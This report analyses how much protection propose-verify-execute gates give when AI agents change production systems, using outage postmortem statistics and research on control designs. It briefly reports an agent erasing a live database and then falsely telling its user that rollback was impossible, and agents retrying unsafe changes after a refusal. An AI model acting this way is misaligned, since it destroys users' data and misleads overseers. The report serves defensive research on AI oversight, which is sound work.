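# How many real outages a propose-verify-execute gate for AI agents would have prevented

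## What a propose-verify-execute gate is and what a postmortem records

A propose-verify-execute gate lets an AI agent change running computer systems without controlling them directly. An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many steps and calls software tools as it goes. It submits each change as a structured request, and a separate program checks the request against data types and written policies. The change takes effect only if the request passes. One can estimate how much protection this gives by going through the written accounts of large outages and counting how many a gate would have stopped, and how many began with a change that was well-formed and permitted but wrong. People or ordinary automation made most of these changes, so the count is hypothetical, based on what the gate would have done if an agent had proposed the same changes.

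The question is somewhat urgent because agents have begun to operate cloud systems as well as answer questions about them. In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced an agent for running software in production. *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (AWS, 2025) places it in a class of agents that work for hours or days without constant intervention. A year later the company NeuBird AI gave its agent the role of incident commander, who directs the response to an outage. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes the company's president as saying that the agent can find a security patch, build it and roll it out within seconds, under the customer's policies and approvals. The president made this claim in a conference interview, and Stevens reports no measurements to support it.

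Other teams give their agents less freedom to act. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, an AI coding tool from Amazon. At 2:30 one Sunday morning, it posted a diagnosis to the ticket in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the on-call engineer. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. One reason for such caution is that language models excel at reading logs but still struggle to tell a cause from a correlation, as *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) reports from reliability work at Anthropic. An agent with that weakness can propose a well-formed change for a bad reason. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on such agents and finds comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but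 much less complete evidence for work closer to changing a configuration.

Most companies respond by having a person review each critical action. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, notes the complaint that agents then spend their time waiting for people. An automatic gate would remove the wait, along with the person who might have noticed something odd.

### From proposal to record

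This report uses several terms from operations, the work of keeping such systems running. Configuration is the values that determine how running software behaves, such as which addresses it answers on. A deployment puts a new version of software or configuration into service. The control plane is the part of a system that sets up and directs the rest. The data plane provides the service itself, such as carrying users' traffic. A rollback restores the previous version after a change goes wrong.

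Suppose a company has a data centre, Site B, that reaches the internet through two providers. Routers at the site announce its blocks of addresses to each provider, and these announcements, called routes, direct traffic from the rest of the internet to the site. The company is leaving the older provider and asks an agent to withdraw the routes announced to that provider. If the agent had the router's password, it could type the commands itself, but with a gate in place it fills in a request instead.

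| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | withdraw routes |
| Site | Site B |
| Provider | the older provider |
| Routes | 192.0.2.0/24 and 198.51.100.0/24 |
| Expected version | 4127 (the routing configuration that the agent read) |
| Start | Monday 7 December 2026, 10:00 |
| Reason | contract ends; traffic moves to the new provider |

The form matters because it determines the whole effect before anything runs. UT Austin's course slides *Authorization you build* contrast this kind of request with giving an agent production credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". That agent works out targets, values and recipients as it runs, so nobody can check them beforehand.

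The type check comes next and tests whether every required field is present, with a value of the right kind, format and range. If the agent had written the second route as 198.51.100.0/42, the check would reject the request, because the number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits identify the block and can't exceed 32. A request with no site would also fail. Some designs, including the one in the slides, then look up whether the named objects exist.

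A well-formed request goes on to the policy check, which compares it with written rules about who may do what, to which targets, when and in what quantity. The company's rules might let this agent withdraw up to five routes at a time, only at Site B and only on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00. A request that lists twelve correctly written routes would fail because it exceeds the limit of five.

The request in the table passes both checks. Its fields are valid, the agent has authority over Site B, two routes are fewer than five, and ten o'clock on a Monday falls inside the permitted hours. But the link to the new provider failed overnight, and the two routes through the older provider are the only way left into the site. When the router withdraws them, Site B loses its connection to the internet. Checking the version number doesn't prevent this, because nobody had changed the routing configuration.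 The change was harmful because of the state of the network at ten o'clock, which the request doesn't include.

Many designs add human approval for the riskier changes. In the UT Austin slides, the approval required depends on an action's consequences and how easily someone can undo it. Reading is automatic, a deployment needs a person's approval, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Each approval covers one exact request, never a goal. Software ties the approval to a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. In the slides' example, the approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent added a third route after the sign-off, the fingerprint would no longer match and the approval would be void. It is less certain that a reviewer would have saved Site B, because the reviewer would have had to think of checking the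 new provider's link, and nothing in the request suggests doing so.

A separate component makes the change, using router credentials that the agent never has. It either holds these credentials or obtains a short-lived one valid only for this task. A careful design also rechecks any stated preconditions immediately before execution, because conditions can change after the first check. The request in this example did not state that the new provider's link must be up, which would have been a useful precondition.

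The last part is a record of what the agent proposed, who approved it and what happened afterwards. This record should not rely on the agent's own account. In an example from the slides, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, then wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

### Designs in use

Policy checks of this kind are older than AI agents. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that evaluates requests from other software against written rules and returns a decision. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* builds a demonstration gate around it. The agent submits a plan for changing infrastructure, and the gateway validates the fields. OPA then denies the request unless the agent's role allows it to act in that environment, the plan's digest matches a registered plan, the plan's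 file name does not end in "-destroy.plan", and the time is within working hours on a weekday. If OPA allows the request, a short-lived program carries out the plan in an isolated workspace and then deletes the workspace.

A policy check applies its rules literally. This one recognises a destructive plan by its file name, so a destructive plan with another name would get past that rule. The article gives the permitted hours in UTC, but its printed code uses New York time. In the article's opening example, an agent instructed to cut costs finds a standby region with no traffic, mistakes it for unused capacity and shuts it down. The harm appears only when the main region fails and traffic has nowhere to go. An agent with full rights would satisfy all four rules if it submitted a registered plan to shrink the standby region on a Tuesday morning, under a file name that didn't mark the plan as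 destructive.

Commercial versions have followed. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced controls that block unauthorized actions from outside the agent's code. In December 2026 the company added Greenlight, now in preview. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default and checks every tool call against approved policies. A language model drafts those policies from a company's procedures and logs. Greenlight then finds conflicting rules and paths to resources the agent should not reach. It does this with automated reasoning, which uses logic to establish what follows from a set of rules without trying every case. Before accepting a new rule, a team can see which past calls it would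 have blocked. These checks give strong assurance that an agent stays within the rules, but the request for Site B was also within the rules.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) is a research design that deals with what can go wrong between approval and execution, starting from three failures. An agent with approval to drain a test server (take it out of service) may present that approval but name a production database as the target. Two tasks may use one approval at the same moment. The reply to a command may also get lost, so the agent repeats the command and the change happens twice.

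Their remedy separates the agent from a trusted control plane, which decides which proposals to admit, and from a gateway, which holds the credentials. When the control plane admits a proposal, it issues a signed grant for one action on one target with exact parameters. Each grant draws on a single-use allowance. The gateway compares the request with the grant, uses the allowance, confirms that the policy is still current and sends the change. To use the allowance, the gateway checks that its entry in a shared database reads "unclaimed" and changes it to "claimed" in the same indivisible step, so only one of two simultaneous attempts can succeed. A replacement grant draws on the same allowance, so reissuing permission creates no extra use. If the reply gets lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and the allowance stays used.

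He and Yu prove two properties from these rules. At most one attempt can spend an allowance, and every change the gateway sends is preceded by a matching grant, a successful claim, and an authorization to send, in that order, even if an attacker controls the agent. The proofs assume that whoever issues grants is trustworthy, that nobody can restore the database to an earlier state, and that every path to the target runs through the gateway.

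The target can add a guard, a condition that must hold for the change to go ahead, such as the expected version number in the Site B request. The guard is strongest when the target tests the condition and makes the change in one step. If the gateway instead tests the condition just before sending the request, the guard is weaker because the condition can become false before the target makes the change.

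He and Yu ran 6,560 competing attempts on 82 allowances and got exactly 82 successes. When 32 calls raced for one grant, one change went through. These tests ran on a single workstation against a mock target, so they support the mechanism but are little evidence of how it would perform on a production network. In one test that bears directly on Site B, the policy was deliberately loose, and a harmful drain obtained a valid grant and went through. He and Yu also describe a service that needs two of its three servers. Two agents each get approval to drain a different server. Both approvals are reasonable when given, but together they take the service below its minimum. The current protocol does not coordinate them. A similar design from the same year, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), has a typed contract, a certificate of admission and a separate broker that executes the change.

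### What a postmortem records

Judging whether a gate would have prevented a real outage requires reconstructing the change that triggered it. The main source for that is the postmortem, the operator's written account of the outage, which Microsoft calls a post incident review. A full postmortem usually includes a timeline, the services and customers affected, the triggering event, the conditions that let the problem spread, how staff detected and ended it, and the planned repairs.

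The engineers who run a service normally write its postmortem, and they are often the same people who worked to end the outage. Many companies ask them to describe decisions without blaming individuals, on the theory that people who fear punishment leave things out. Managers, lawyers and communications staff have usually reviewed the version that customers read. The company has an interest in how the outage is described, and outsiders can seldom check the account. Postmortems also vary widely in detail. One operator may print the faulty command, while another may write only "a configuration change", which doesn't show whether the change had all its fields or which rules applied to it. Some postmortems will therefore contain too little detail to judge whether a gate would have prevented the outage.

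The most important distinction in reading these documents is between the trigger and the latent defect. The trigger is the event that set off the outage. A latent defect is a fault already in the system that does no harm until some change or load activates it. Suppose the postmortem for Site B finds that the alarm on the new provider's link had gone to a disused mailbox since engineers installed it in August. The trigger is the withdrawal at 10:00 on Monday. The misdirected alarm is a latent defect, and the dead link is a condition it hid. The postmortem might well list the alarm under "root cause", since that is what the team intends to repair.

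The withdrawal went through the gate and passed, but a count by root cause would file the outage under monitoring, and the gate would seem to have had nothing to do with it. It is just as easy to treat the gate as relevant when it had nothing to check. For example, a defect can lie dormant until traffic rises or a certificate expires, with no change proposed that day. An earlier change may have introduced the defect, perhaps months before, but whether a gate would have stopped that change is a separate question, and the postmortem often has too little detail to answer it.

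## What type and policy checks can and cannot decide

In the Site B example, both checks worked correctly and the site still lost its connection. To judge what a gate would have done in real outages, we need to know exactly what follows when a gate that works correctly allows a change.

### The guarantee

Bilal and colleagues state the guarantee for agents that run networks. They treat a gate as a function g(a, E, Π, I) that returns "allow" or "deny". Here a is the proposed action, E is the evidence the agent has collected, Π is the written policy, and I is a set of invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as "customers can reach the payment servers". If the gate is sound for its declared model and the properties it checks, this guarantees only that every change it allows satisfies those policies and invariants in that model.

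A sound gate never allows a change that breaks one of the checked properties. It may also refuse harmless changes, and a gate that refused everything would still be sound. The gate tests changes against the declared model, a simplified description of the system. At Site B this model contained the agent's role, the names of sites and providers, a limit of five routes, and the clock. It didn't contain the state of any link, so the gate couldn't test whether the site would stay connected.

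Bilal and colleagues name four conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover. The first is unmodelled state, such as the dead link. The second is stale evidence, meaning facts that have changed since the agent collected them. The third is a checker defect, which is a fault in the gate or its rules. The fourth is actuator failure, in which the component that carries out the change does something other than what the gate approved, such as updating only half of the routers.

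Checker defects can be hard to notice because a broken rule may look exactly like a working one. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for agents' tool calls. Some of its draft rules referred to an argument that the tool does not have. In one version of the system, a rule with this fault never fires, so the call it should forbid goes through. By comparing the names in each rule with the tool's published names, the system found nine such faults among 132 draft rules for airline and retail customer service. This comparison does not check the rules against the policy text, so it can't detect a missing rule.

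A count of preventable outages can leave out checker defects and actuator failures by assuming that the gate works as specified, but this assumption biases the count in the gate's favour.

### How a permitted change can still do harm

Even a gate that works as specified can allow a harmful change in at least five ways. In the simplest case, nobody wrote down the property that mattered. For example, a rule might let an agent delete any archived file older than 90 days, even if that file holds the only key to last year's backups.

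Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, produced this failure on purpose. They defined sixteen infrastructure operations and gave each a written safety condition, which the database tested in the same step as the change. No unsafe change got through in the situations the conditions covered. The researchers then tried five hazards the conditions left out, with 20 trials each, and every trial ended in an unsafe change. In one hazard, an agent added workers to an overloaded job after the shared quota had run out. The condition required, among other things, that the job be overloaded and that policy allow the change, but it did not mention the quota. A separate scoring program flagged all five hazards, but the researchers had given it rules for them.

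A gate can also apply the right rule to outdated information. Suppose it finds at 9:00 that no job uses a dataset and approves the deletion. A new job starts using the dataset at 9:01, and the deletion goes ahead at 9:02. Even a check made in the same step as the deletion can miss the new job. Zheng and colleagues added a check for new references to the data to the deletion command itself. It worked if the new reference was already in the database, but if another program was still partway through adding it, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. Preventing this required both programs to take turns using a shared lock.

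Version numbers help only if they come from a reliable source. The Site B request stated that the agent had read version 4127 of the routing configuration. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the small model Phi-4-mini miscopied the version number from its input in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the current version, and an outdated change passed. Other small models copied the number correctly. No unsafe change passed in this way when the surrounding software recorded the version itself, so the gateway should keep its own record of which version the agent read.

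Two changes can each be safe alone but do harm together. In *KedgeFlow*, two approved requests each drained a different server, and together they left a service below its minimum. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar general result about agents' capabilities. Suppose one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and together these give the forbidden capability C. Neither agent can reach C alone, and a diagram that connects capabilities only in pairs does not show the danger. Validating each component separately therefore does not formally guarantee that the whole system is safe.

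A gate can catch some combinations of actions if it records earlier actions and has rules that relate them to the current one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that checking single calls was the easier part. When the researchers removed the rules about how data moves between calls, the system still checked single calls correctly but allowed combinations it should have blocked. Someone still has to think of the relevant combination and write a rule for it.

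The steps of a single change can also interact to cause a fault, even if the final configuration is correct. Routers don't all update at the same moment, so two of them may briefly send traffic back and forth to each other. Bilal and colleagues therefore require every invariant to hold throughout the rollout, which a check of the final configuration can't establish.

Fourth, the request can misstate what somebody wanted. Suppose an operator asks an agent to restart the payment service, meaning the test copy, and the agent submits a valid request to restart the live copy, which it also has permission to restart. A type check confirms only that the service name is a real name in the right format. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds a check on where each value came from, so that text in an error log can't determine which tool an agent uses or mark a change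 as approved. Even this gate does not check whether the effect is desirable, so a change can be wrong even when every value in it came from an authorised source.

Bilal and colleagues give a test that detects some of these cases. If two changes both pass every check but send some traffic along different paths, the checks cannot determine which one the operator wanted. This usually happens when rules overlap. For instance, an operator asks to block a range of addresses that includes one already on the permitted list, without saying which rule takes priority. The agent should then ask the operator instead of choosing. The test would not help with the payment service, because nothing in the network's rules indicates that the operator meant the other copy.

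Finally, a correct change can trigger a hidden bug. For example, a request might raise the number of servers in a pool from 40 to 41, within the permitted limit of 50. But the load balancer, which shares traffic among the servers, has an unknown bug that makes it crash on any list longer than 40. Some faults appear only under a particular combination of settings, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to a branch of software testing that searches for such combinations.

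Bilal and colleagues warn that having tests is not the same as having tested the lines that just changed. They propose a risk score for each change Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast is the possible extent of the damage, novelty is the distance from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how well the tests exercise what the change touches. The operator sets the weights α, β and γ, and the gate refuses changes whose score exceeds a threshold. Such a score could hold back an unusual change, but adding one server to a pool of 40 looks routine and would probably score low unless someone noticed that no test had used a list longer than 40.

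### What certificates and proofs add

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* describes a more elaborate gate than a list of rules. It turns the agent's request into a contract that specifies the target, the conditions before and after the change, and how to undo it. A collector attaches evidence, such as health measurements and the incident ticket. The system then scores the likely consequences as a weighted sum of five terms: blast radius, new privileges, sensitivity of the data, difficulty of reversal, and uncertainty. Requests with higher scores get more review. Restarting a server that stores no data needs only a policy check, while a firewall change needs a person's signature and votes from several automated reviewers.

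The gate admits a contract only if the policy permits the action, the evidence is fresh and comes from a trusted source, every required review is complete, and the authority to act is still valid. It then issues a signed certificate that ties the approval to that contract, evidence and policy version. This partly solves the problem of stale approvals, because the approval becomes void if the policy changes or the certificate expires.

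The component that executes the change also checks for drift, meaning a difference between the system at approval and the system now. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, define the check as follows:

distance(relevant state at approval, relevant state now) ≤ tolerance

In one example, an agent gets approval to open a firewall port for a block of addresses. Someone retires that part of the network before the port opens, so the broker blocks the change.

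The drift check would not necessarily have prevented the outage at Site B. It compares only the facts that somebody has marked as relevant, and the new provider's link might not be among them. Even if it were, the check would have found no change, because the link had failed overnight and was down both when the gate approved the request on Monday morning and when the router carried it out. Site B needed a rule that the link must be up. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* acknowledges that its design "cannot correct policies that are incomplete, stale, or contradictory". The design's consequence score can also be too low when a dependency is hidden.

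Another approach is to prove properties of the policy itself. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents that run commands in a Linux terminal. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records what the command does. It translates that record into a short list of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, the system makes the changes permanent; otherwise it discards them.

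Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose a company lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site but wants to keep its server inventory private. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. A check that examined each command separately would treat the two uploads alike.

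Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for programs and for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. One group of proofs concerns the policy engine. It shows, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Another group concerns the particular policy from their experiments, which has 24 rules. The statement to prove has this form:

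for every sequence of actions ā, bad(exec(S₀, ā)) is false

Here S₀ is the starting state, and exec(S₀, ā) is the state after the system processes the sequence ā under the policy. The proof uses induction to show that the starting state is not bad and that no permitted action leads from an acceptable state to a bad one. So no sequence of permitted actions, however long, ends in a bad state. Testing can't guarantee this, because it covers only the sequences that somebody tries.

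The researchers proved seven such properties. One is that secret data never reaches the agent, and another is that the agent never sends anything to a blocked site. The proofs cover abstract actions, so they protect a real machine only if Tether translates commands correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated commands and with an agent instructed to get around it. They found and repaired gaps, including one that involved hard links, which give one file several names.

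All seven properties concern secrecy, privileges, protected files or permitted network destinations. None requires a service to stay available, and the model does not represent routes or server capacity. A policy could therefore satisfy all seven properties and still let an agent cause an outage. Someone could add routes to the model and prove that a site always keeps at least one, but only after deciding that this property mattered. Sistla and colleagues also say that no formal monitor of this kind can stop an agent from writing harmful code in a file it has permission to edit.

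The remaining gap has a simple logical form. A sound gate or a proof about a policy establishes the first of these statements, and protection from harm requires both:

1. If the gate allows a change, the change satisfies every written property.
2. If a change is harmful, it violates at least one written property.

Certificates and proofs don't establish the second statement, because it is about the world outside the policy. Evidence for it has to come from experience, including postmortems. Each outage that followed a permitted change is a counterexample. Closing the gap can be slow. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop.

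### Grading an outage

Grading requires a boundary between policy checks and state-aware checks, which is not obvious. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies gates that read a database before each call, for example to check whether an airline booking is eligible for cancellation. Such a gate needs current facts to apply a written rule. *OpenKedge* (2026) gives two examples from simulated cloud systems. In one, an agent tries to shut down a server it believes is unused, although other services depend on it. In the other, an agent tries to reduce a cluster's capacity during peak traffic. Both requests are well-formed, and the gate refuses them only after checking the live state of the system.

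For grading, a rule counts as policy if the gate can apply it using the request, the clock, and its own lists of roles, targets and limits. If the rule needs current facts about the running system, such as traffic or dependencies, the outage belongs under "needs system state". The grade then depends on five questions in a fixed order, and the first answer that matches the middle column decides it.

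| Question | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the postmortem identify the trigger and, if it was a change, what the change contained? | No | Cannot tell |
| 2. Was the trigger a change that an agent could have submitted to the gate? | No | Outside the gate |
| 3. Would a type check have rejected it? | Yes | Stopped by type |
| 4. Would a policy that operators could reasonably have written before the outage have rejected it? | Yes | Stopped by policy |
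| 5. Could a model, simulation or test of the live system have predicted the harm? | Yes | Needs system state |
| | No | Shows only in operation |

Site B gets the grade "needs system state". The trigger was a change, and the request was well-formed and within the limits on targets, times and quantities, but a check of the remaining links would have predicted the harm. The pool with 41 servers gets "shows only in operation", unless the operator had a test system large enough to reproduce the crash.

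The words "before the outage" in the fourth question are important because they exclude rules that an operator would think to write only after the outage. Once the load balancer has crashed, anyone can write a rule that limits the pool to 40 servers. If rules like that counted, a gate would appear to prevent almost every outage that began with a change. A limit on how many servers one request may remove does count, because an operator could set it without ever having had an outage.

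People will disagree about which rules operators could reasonably have written, so each outage should be graded twice. Under the strict reading, a rule counts only if the postmortem shows that the change broke it and there is evidence that operators knew to write it, for example because the company already used it elsewhere or published guidance recommended it. Under the generous reading, any rule counts if a careful operator could have written it with the knowledge of the time. The grader also resolves gaps in the postmortem in the gate's favour if the rest of the account makes that likely. The difference between the two results shows how much the answer depends on judgement.

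### From grades to a share of outages

The share of outages that a gate would have prevented is a product of three shares:

share prevented = share of outages triggered by a change × share of those changes that go through the gate × share of those that the gate rejects

Here, a change "goes through" the gate if someone submits it for checking, whatever the result. Each share applies only to what remains after the previous one. If a company reported that its gate rejects a quarter of harmful changes, for example, that would not mean the gate prevents a quarter of its outages.

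Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 100 outages and that changes triggered 60 of them. If 80% of those changes go through the gate, it checks 48. If it rejects 25% of the 48, it prevents 12 outages, or 12% of the total (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.12).

The gate does not cover 52 of these outages. Forty were not triggered by a change, and in the other 12 the change took a route outside the gate. The gate prevents 12 outages through type or policy checks. The remaining 36 began with changes that were well-formed but wrong, and detecting the error either requires system state or is possible only in operation. Sending every change through the gate would raise the share of outages prevented from 12% to 15%. Doubling the share of changes that the gate rejects would instead raise it to 24%.

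No outage in the example is graded "cannot tell". A real count should list such outages separately, because leaving them out means assuming they resemble the rest, which could be wrong if companies are vaguer about some kinds of outage than others.

The formula also counts every rejection as a prevented outage, which is optimistic because an agent may try again after a refusal. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and let them read a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents repeated the unsafe change after 48.2% of refusals. This fell to 1.6% when the refusal message included the failed condition and its current value. A gate that works as specified will refuse the same request again, but the agent might find a different request that passes and does the same harm. The formula also omits false rejections. A gate that prevents 12 outages might prolong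 another by refusing an urgent repair.

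## What companies' incident statistics say about valid but harmful changes

The share of outages that a gate would prevent depends first on how many outages begin with a change. Google's standard postmortem template records the trigger separately from the root cause, so triggers can be counted. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* summarises a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017 and lists the eight most common triggers.

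| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Binary push | 37% |
| Configuration push | 31% |
| Change in how users behave | 9% |
| Data-processing pipeline | 6% |
| Service provider change | 5% |
| Declining performance | 5% |
| Management of capacity | 5% |
| Hardware fault | 2% |

Binary pushes, which put new program code into service, and configuration pushes, which do the same for new settings, together triggered 68% of the outages. A gate would have had nothing to check when users changed their behaviour or hardware failed. The entries for pipelines, service providers and capacity are less clear, because some of those outages may also have begun with a change by someone at Google.

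The most common root cause was software, at 41.35%, followed by development process failures (20.23%), complex system behaviour (16.90%), deployment planning (6.74%) and network failure (2.75%). Triggers and root causes appear in separate lists, so we can't tell how many outages had a configuration push as their trigger and a software fault as their root cause. In those outages, a valid change may have activated a latent defect.

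Facebook, now Meta, had fewer incidents when employees were likely to be making fewer changes. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) reports that incidents fell substantially at weekends, although traffic stayed level. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees wrote each other's performance reviews. Most of these incidents were too minor for users to notice, so the pattern may be weaker for major outages.

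A type of change can trigger a large share of outages because it is made often, even if each change carries little risk. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) considers whether this explains why configuration appears so often in postmortems. The author doubts it and suggests other reasons, including that companies have put more engineering into making code deployments safe than configuration changes, and that settings are hard to test outside production. The number of changes still matters for a gate, because it could wrongly reject any harmless one. Facebook's engineers committed thousands of configuration changes a day, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

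### Facebook's configuration incidents

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes the system behind those daily changes and classifies the company's high-impact incidents over three months. According to the summary in Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, 16% of those incidents were related to configuration.

The paper sorted these incidents into three types. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) describes them as common errors such as typos and out-of-bound values, subtle errors that lead to problems such as slow responses, and valid changes that exposed software bugs. Valid changes made up 22% of the configuration incidents, according to Xu and Legunsen's *Configuration Testing* (2019), so common and subtle errors made up the other 78%.

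A configuration gate at Facebook that rejected every change containing an error would have prevented 12.5% of the high-impact incidents (0.16 × 0.78). A real gate would have prevented fewer, because a setting that causes trouble only under heavy load can satisfy every rule about its format and range. Another 3.5% of the incidents (0.16 × 0.22) began with a valid configuration change that exposed a bug.

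Configuration's share at Facebook is about half its share at Google, but the two companies counted different things. Facebook's figure covers only high-impact incidents over a short period, and an incident "related to configuration" may not have been triggered by a configuration change. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) gives a third set of figures, for network incidents inside Facebook's data centres from 2011 to 2018. Misconfiguration caused 13%, routine maintenance such as firmware upgrades 17%, and bugs in network devices 12%. Investigators could not determine the cause of 29%, even with access to internal records. Outsiders with only public postmortems will probably have to grade a fair number of outages "cannot tell".

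### How many configuration mistakes break a rule

A gate's value also depends on how many harmful configuration changes a type or policy check could reject. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations. Customers of a commercial storage system accounted for 309, and users of four open-source systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server, accounted for the other 237.

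Depending on the system, 70.0–85.5% of the misconfigurations were mistakes in setting a parameter, which is a named value such as a memory limit. The rest involved incompatible software or wrongly arranged components. Among the parameter mistakes, 38.1–53.7% used illegal values, which clearly violated a format or a rule, and the other 46.3–61.9% used legal values that were wrong for the purpose. Xu and Legunsen give 46.3–61.9% as a share of all misconfigurations that affected production, but in the original study it is a share of parameter mistakes only.

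A checker would have to look beyond the request to detect some of the mistakes. In 12.2–29.7% of the parameter mistakes, two values were inconsistent, so a checker would need both values and a rule connecting them. Of all the misconfigurations, 21.7–57.3% involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines.

A more recent study, *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), reports similar results from 772 cases that users had described on technical forums and support channels and had solved by changing a setting. Two evaluators classified each case independently. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

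In 22.15% of cases, the setting broke a constraint that the software's developers had defined. Only 54 cases, or 7% of the total, were syntax errors such as a missing bracket. Others involved settings that conflicted with each other. One MySQL user, for example, set the row-reading buffer larger than the maximum packet size, and the data import failed. Manuals often omit such constraints, so whoever writes a gate's rules might not know about them.

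In another 272 cases (35.23%), the software couldn't use a resource it needed. In 178 of these, the setting named a resource that didn't exist, such as a file at the wrong path. A gate that kept a list of valid names could reject such a request, so the grade would be "stopped by policy". But in one case, a user told Apache to connect to another program through a port that nothing was listening on. Only a check of the running system would reveal that, so the grade would be "needs system state".

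Misunderstandings of what a setting does made up 259 of the cases (33.55%). One user wanted to accept larger file uploads and raised the limit in PHP, the language that ran the site. The new value was valid and PHP's limit did rise, but uploads still failed because Nginx, the web server in front of PHP, enforced its own limit. In 112 of the 259 cases, the software gave no obvious sign of trouble, such as a crash.

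The remaining category, faulty integration of components, accounts for 12.95%. The four categories add up to 802 cases instead of 772, so some cases apparently count twice and the shares can't simply be added. A gate could have rejected roughly 22% of the cases if it caught only the broken constraints, and at most about 45% if it also caught every nonexistent resource. For the data from Yin and colleagues, multiplying the share of parameter mistakes by the share with illegal values gives an equivalent range of 27–46%.

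The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but both probably make the gate look more effective than it would be. They assume that somebody has written down every rule the software's developers had in mind. Their data also come from people configuring software that others had written, often without an operations team to review the change.

### A rough figure for all outages

We can combine these results with Google's triggers to get a rough estimate of the share of outages that a type check on configuration would prevent:

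31% × (70.0–85.5%) × (38.1–53.7%) ≈ 8–14%

The three factors are the share of outages triggered by configuration pushes, the share of misconfigurations that were parameter mistakes, and the share of those mistakes that used illegal values. The low end is 0.31 × 0.700 × 0.381 = 0.083, and the high end is 0.31 × 0.855 × 0.537 = 0.142. Replacing the last two factors with the 22–45% from Liu and colleagues gives 7–14%.

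On the same assumptions, the gate would allow the configuration pushes behind another 17–23% of outages. If it also allowed every binary push, 54–60% of outages would begin with a change the gate had allowed, or about four to seven for each outage it prevented.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the second and third factors in the product come from mistakes by storage customers and users of open-source software, not from the configuration pushes that caused outages at Google. The two groups could differ a great deal. Someone who mistypes an option and finds that a new server won't start may ask for help on a forum, and the case enters a study. An engineer at a large company who makes the same mistake will probably notice it before the server carries any traffic, so it won't cause an outage.

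The 8–14% range also understates the uncertainty. It reflects differences among the systems that Yin and colleagues examined but not the mismatch between populations, so the true figure for a given company could easily lie outside it.

### Changes that had already passed a check

The most important difference between these populations is that large operators already check configuration changes. Tang and colleagues describe four safeguards at Facebook. Programs called validators tested each new configuration against rules written for it, and an engineer reviewed the change. Changes that affected the user-facing site also went through automatic tests in an isolated copy. Finally, the system applied the change to a few servers and monitored their health before continuing, which is staged execution. The validators worked much like a gate's type check, so the company's 16% consists largely of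 incidents that such checks had failed to prevent.

Suppose engineers at each of two companies submit 100 harmful configuration changes, 45 of which contain illegal values. Company A has no validator, so all 100 changes cause outages, and a gate could have prevented 45% of them. Company B has a validator that rejects 40 of the 45, so its records show 60 outages, of which only five, or 8%, involved an illegal value. Using B's records to predict the share of outages a gate would prevent at A would give 8% instead of 45%. Using A's records to predict how much a new gate would add at B would overestimate the benefit.

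The estimate of 8–14% mixes the two kinds of data. It is probably too high for a company like Facebook, whose validators already reject many illegal values. It may be too low for a company with no checks, because mistakes that a validator would have rejected reach production and raise configuration's share of outages.

Researchers who study incidents at large operators describe something close to Company B. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience analysing hundreds of incidents caused by configuration. They report that trivial mistakes such as typos were rarely to blame, which they credit to review and validation. More often, a valid change had exposed a dormant bug or broken an undocumented constraint.

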